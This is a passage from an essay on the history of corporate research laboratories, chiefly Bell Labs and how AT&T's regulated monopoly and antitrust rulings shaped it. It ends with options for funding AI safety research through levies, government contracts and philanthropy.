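RCA, the American radio and television company, had a laboratory much like Kelly's. According to Hagley Library's *David Sarnoff Research Center records*, RCA's manufacturing units had controlled its research and judged it by their own short-term goals. In 1941 RCA put all its research groups under one central organization, which opened a laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, the next year. The laboratory's staff led the development of color television. George Heilmeier, whose questions DARPA managers still have to answer, led the team that made the first liquid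 crystal displays. To keep researchers in touch with the business, RCA's product divisions paid for and directed their own small laboratories on the Princeton site, eleven of them in 1962.

RCA then lost heavily on general-purpose computers, and the laboratory spent much of its effort trying to rescue that business until RCA sold it in 1972. By 1974 only 7 percent of the laboratory's research was long-term exploratory work. Its biggest project of the decade was the VideoDisc, which stored video on vinyl discs. The VideoDisc was a remarkable technical achievement, but it could not compete with VHS tapes, and RCA dropped it in 1984, three years after putting it on sale. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and soon gave the laboratory to SRI, the nonprofit that later received PARC. GE promised the laboratory $250 million in contracts over five years but kept its intellectual property, which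 earned more than $250 million a year.

Interval Research was a more deliberate copy of a famous laboratory. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in Palo Alto in 1992 with David Liddle, who had led the development of the Xerox Star. Allen promised about $100 million over ten years, and Liddle hired several PARC veterans and gave them time to explore. Allen closed it in 2000 without a major product. Interval had many of PARC's methods and some of its people, but PARC had started when personal computing was almost unexplored.

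Both laboratories are still only examples that people remembered. The directories of industrial laboratories that American publishers issued for most of the last century provide a fuller record. *The Report of Corporate Research Labs’ Death Was an Exaggeration*, which Natalya Vinokurova presented at the Business History Conference in 2025, uses the directories from 1921 to 1998. Companies with laboratories got 4.7 to 11 percent less from their research spending than companies without them. The paper attributes the gap to parochialism within the laboratories.

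This result weakens the case for more industrial laboratories, though the comparison may be unfair to them, since companies may build laboratories for their hardest problems. Directories also contain little information about how managers treated researchers. Testing whether freedom helped would require finding that information for hundreds of laboratories, most of them obscure.

### Who paid for Bell Labs

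Regulators set American telephone prices so that AT&T's companies could cover their costs and earn a permitted return on what they had invested. In simplified form,

R = C + sK,

where R is the revenue the regulators allow, C is the company's costs, K is the capital invested in the network and s is the permitted rate of return. AT&T's local telephone companies paid their parent a small percentage of their revenue for research and other services. Regulators sometimes disputed the amount but generally accepted the payment as a cost. If it rose by $10 million, the companies could in time raise their prices enough to get the $10 million back. AT&T had about 50 million telephones in the mid-1950s, so the increase would have cost 20 cents a year for each one.

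Monopoly rents are the extra profit a firm earns because it has no rivals. Regulation limited AT&T's rents, so the monopoly helped research mainly in two other ways. Customers who had no alternative covered the cost, and no competitor could use the results to win them away. In 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones, and its subsidiary Western Electric made over 90 percent of the equipment, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). A better cable therefore saved money for the company that had paid to invent it. In a competitive industry, rivals might have copied the cable and cut their prices.

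The research also helped AT&T keep its monopoly. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs, which had worked on radar and ciphers during World War II, and intervened on AT&T's behalf. In 1952 the government froze the case because of the Korean War. The defense secretary later told the attorney general that removing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation." The attorney general had already asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury."

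### The patents that Bell had to share

The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force.

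Before the decree, AT&T charged licensees 1 to 6 percent of their sales, and it gave up these royalties to settle a lawsuit. The account by Tsao, who proposed the "Bell Labs X" laboratories, is more flattering. He writes that Bell Labs gave its advances freely to the nation because a monopoly could afford to be altruistic.

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure how much the patents had been holding back later inventions. Inventors still had to cite any Bell patent they built on, so the citations in other companies' patents give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technical field, and number of citations in the five years before the lawsuit. They used only patents issued before 1949, in case the lawsuit had changed what AT&T chose to patent.

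From 1949 to 1954 the two groups collected citations at nearly the same rate. The Bell patents pulled ahead in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents as part of a settlement, and the gap closed by 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more than they would have without the decree, or about 1,000 extra citations. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and 6 percent among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, thought the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to start.

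But all of the gain came from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, anyone could now use Bell's technology, but AT&T's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study. A university group with a free alignment method may be in a similar position to those telephone makers.

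### After the break-up

A second lawsuit, filed in 1974, led AT&T to give up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. They became seven independent firms. These firms could buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Many people feared for Bell Labs, which had lost its captive customers.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies Bell had worked on with patents in similar technologies where it had not been active. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents in Bell's technologies than the comparison implied, or about 1,065 more a year, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patents fell by about a quarter, but the number of its most influential patents did not fall.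 New patents also covered a wider range of approaches, and the industry spent more on research, so the increase probably wasn't just a change in how companies used patents.

If this is right, AT&T's monopoly paid for a superb laboratory and also discouraged a good deal of research elsewhere. Admirers count the inventions that came out of Bell Labs, but there is no record of the telephones and switches that other firms never developed because AT&T would not have bought or connected them.

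Patents are a poor guide to basic science, though, and a few years is a short time in which to judge it. Bell physicists kept doing excellent work for a while. In 1985 Steven Chu and colleagues there used lasers to cool atoms almost to absolute zero, and Chu later shared a Nobel Prize for such work. But in 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, by then the laboratory's owner, pulled out of basic physics research.

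### The retreat from science

Other large companies were making similar decisions. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh reported that research, as opposed to development, fell from about 30 percent of American business R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, that patents now draw less on novel science. The drop coincided with the withdrawal of large firms from science, especially the physical sciences, as measured by their publications.

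This can be true even though the directories show that corporate laboratories grew in number and size over the century. A company can keep its laboratory and stop doing science there, as happened at Bell Labs when half the researchers moved to joint projects with business units.

Part of the cause was a steep drop in government contracts awarded without competition after the Cold War waned, which Casey Nemecek describes in a summary of work by Arora and Belenzon. Those contracts had guaranteed companies a buyer, which made large, open-ended projects less risky. Universities and start-ups also took over some of the work. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) gives the Covid-19 vaccines as an example. University researchers did some of the foundational science, start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna developed key parts of the technology, and established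 drug companies tested and distributed most of the doses.

In a 2021 paper, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. AT&T had hardly any rivals. The paper's result is discouraging for safety research at AI companies, because the findings that would do the most good are the ones that every rival could use.

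### Methods as well as money

Tsao thinks people who blame the loss of corporate laboratories on the loss of monopolies throw out "the baby with the bathwater" by overlooking how the labs did research. In his account, Bell Labs started from practical problems and worked back to new science, which universities rarely do. Money alone doesn't explain this approach, which took Claude Shannon from work on codes and noisy telephone lines to a general theory of information.

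American electric utilities, like AT&T, had captive customers and regulated prices, and could have charged research to their customers as AT&T did. But for decades they did very little research and left invention to the firms that sold them equipment. They set up a joint research institute in the early 1970s, after Congress had threatened to create a public one. A secure income allowed AT&T to build Bell Labs but didn't force it to, and the people who ran the company and the laboratory deserve credit for what they did with the money.

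This doesn't settle which of their methods mattered. Tsao's plan could help, because his laboratories would choose their own methods, and the funder would have records of the ones it closed as well as the ones it kept. But ten laboratories is a small sample. Suppose five of them let researchers choose their problems, five don't, and the choice has no effect on how well they do. If reviewers closed three, all three would come from the same group one time in six by chance. A funder could learn more from fifty small laboratories than from ten large ones, though small ones might not have the mix of specialists that made Bell Labs productive.

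Arora and Belenzon don't think reviving the corporate laboratory is enough, and they prefer closer partnerships between companies and universities. Works in Progress' *Whatever happened to the industrial R&D lab?* is more hopeful that the corporate laboratory is coming back, and warns against aggressive antitrust cases aimed at large firms that grow through their own research. The evidence from 1984 weakens that warning, at least for a company that uses its monopoly to shut out competitors.

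### How AI companies pay for research

AI companies have a great deal of money but much less financial security than AT&T had. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent several billion more, with investors making up the difference. If it spends another $10 million on safety research, no regulator will guarantee that it can recover the cost from its customers. It can raise its prices, but customers can then switch to Anthropic or Google.

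Google comes closest to the old pattern, because its search business pays for much of its AI research. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The following year he ordered it to share some search data with competitors, a remedy somewhat like the one AT&T accepted in 1956. Even so, competition has changed how Google treats its research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some AI papers to protect its lead.

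Neither a competitive market nor a monopoly would reliably pay for safety research. Suppose a new method for detecting deception costs $30 million to develop. By preventing failures, it would save each of five AI companies $10 million and the public $200 million. No single company would pay $30 million to save $10 million, but a monopolist would pay because it would save all $50 million. If the method saved each company only $4 million, the monopolist would save only $20 million and would refuse too, even though the public would still be far better off with the method. AT&T's arrangement with its regulators would have removed the cost to the company, but someone there would still have had to want the research.

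Companies pay for safety work that improves their products or protects their reputation, but they underfund research that mainly benefits other people.

A government could copy the useful part of AT&T's finances without the monopoly by charging every AI company the same small share of its revenue and spending the money on safety research. No company would fall behind its rivals by paying. One percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $130 million, more than three times what the UK's Alignment Project has raised. Customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices, as telephone customers did. The levy wouldn't apply to companies in other countries, and it wouldn't give researchers access to anyone's AI models.

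Governments could also become the kind of customer that Cold War laboratories had. An agency that buys AI systems could promise a large contract to the first company whose agents pass a demanding safety test, giving companies a commercial reason to do alignment research. For now, public money mostly goes to outside researchers through grants.

Philanthropists can move faster than governments and fund research whose findings neither companies nor governments would welcome. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call in 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the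 company's shares. If much of that money goes to safety research, a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the grants just as the companies were looking for research to cut.
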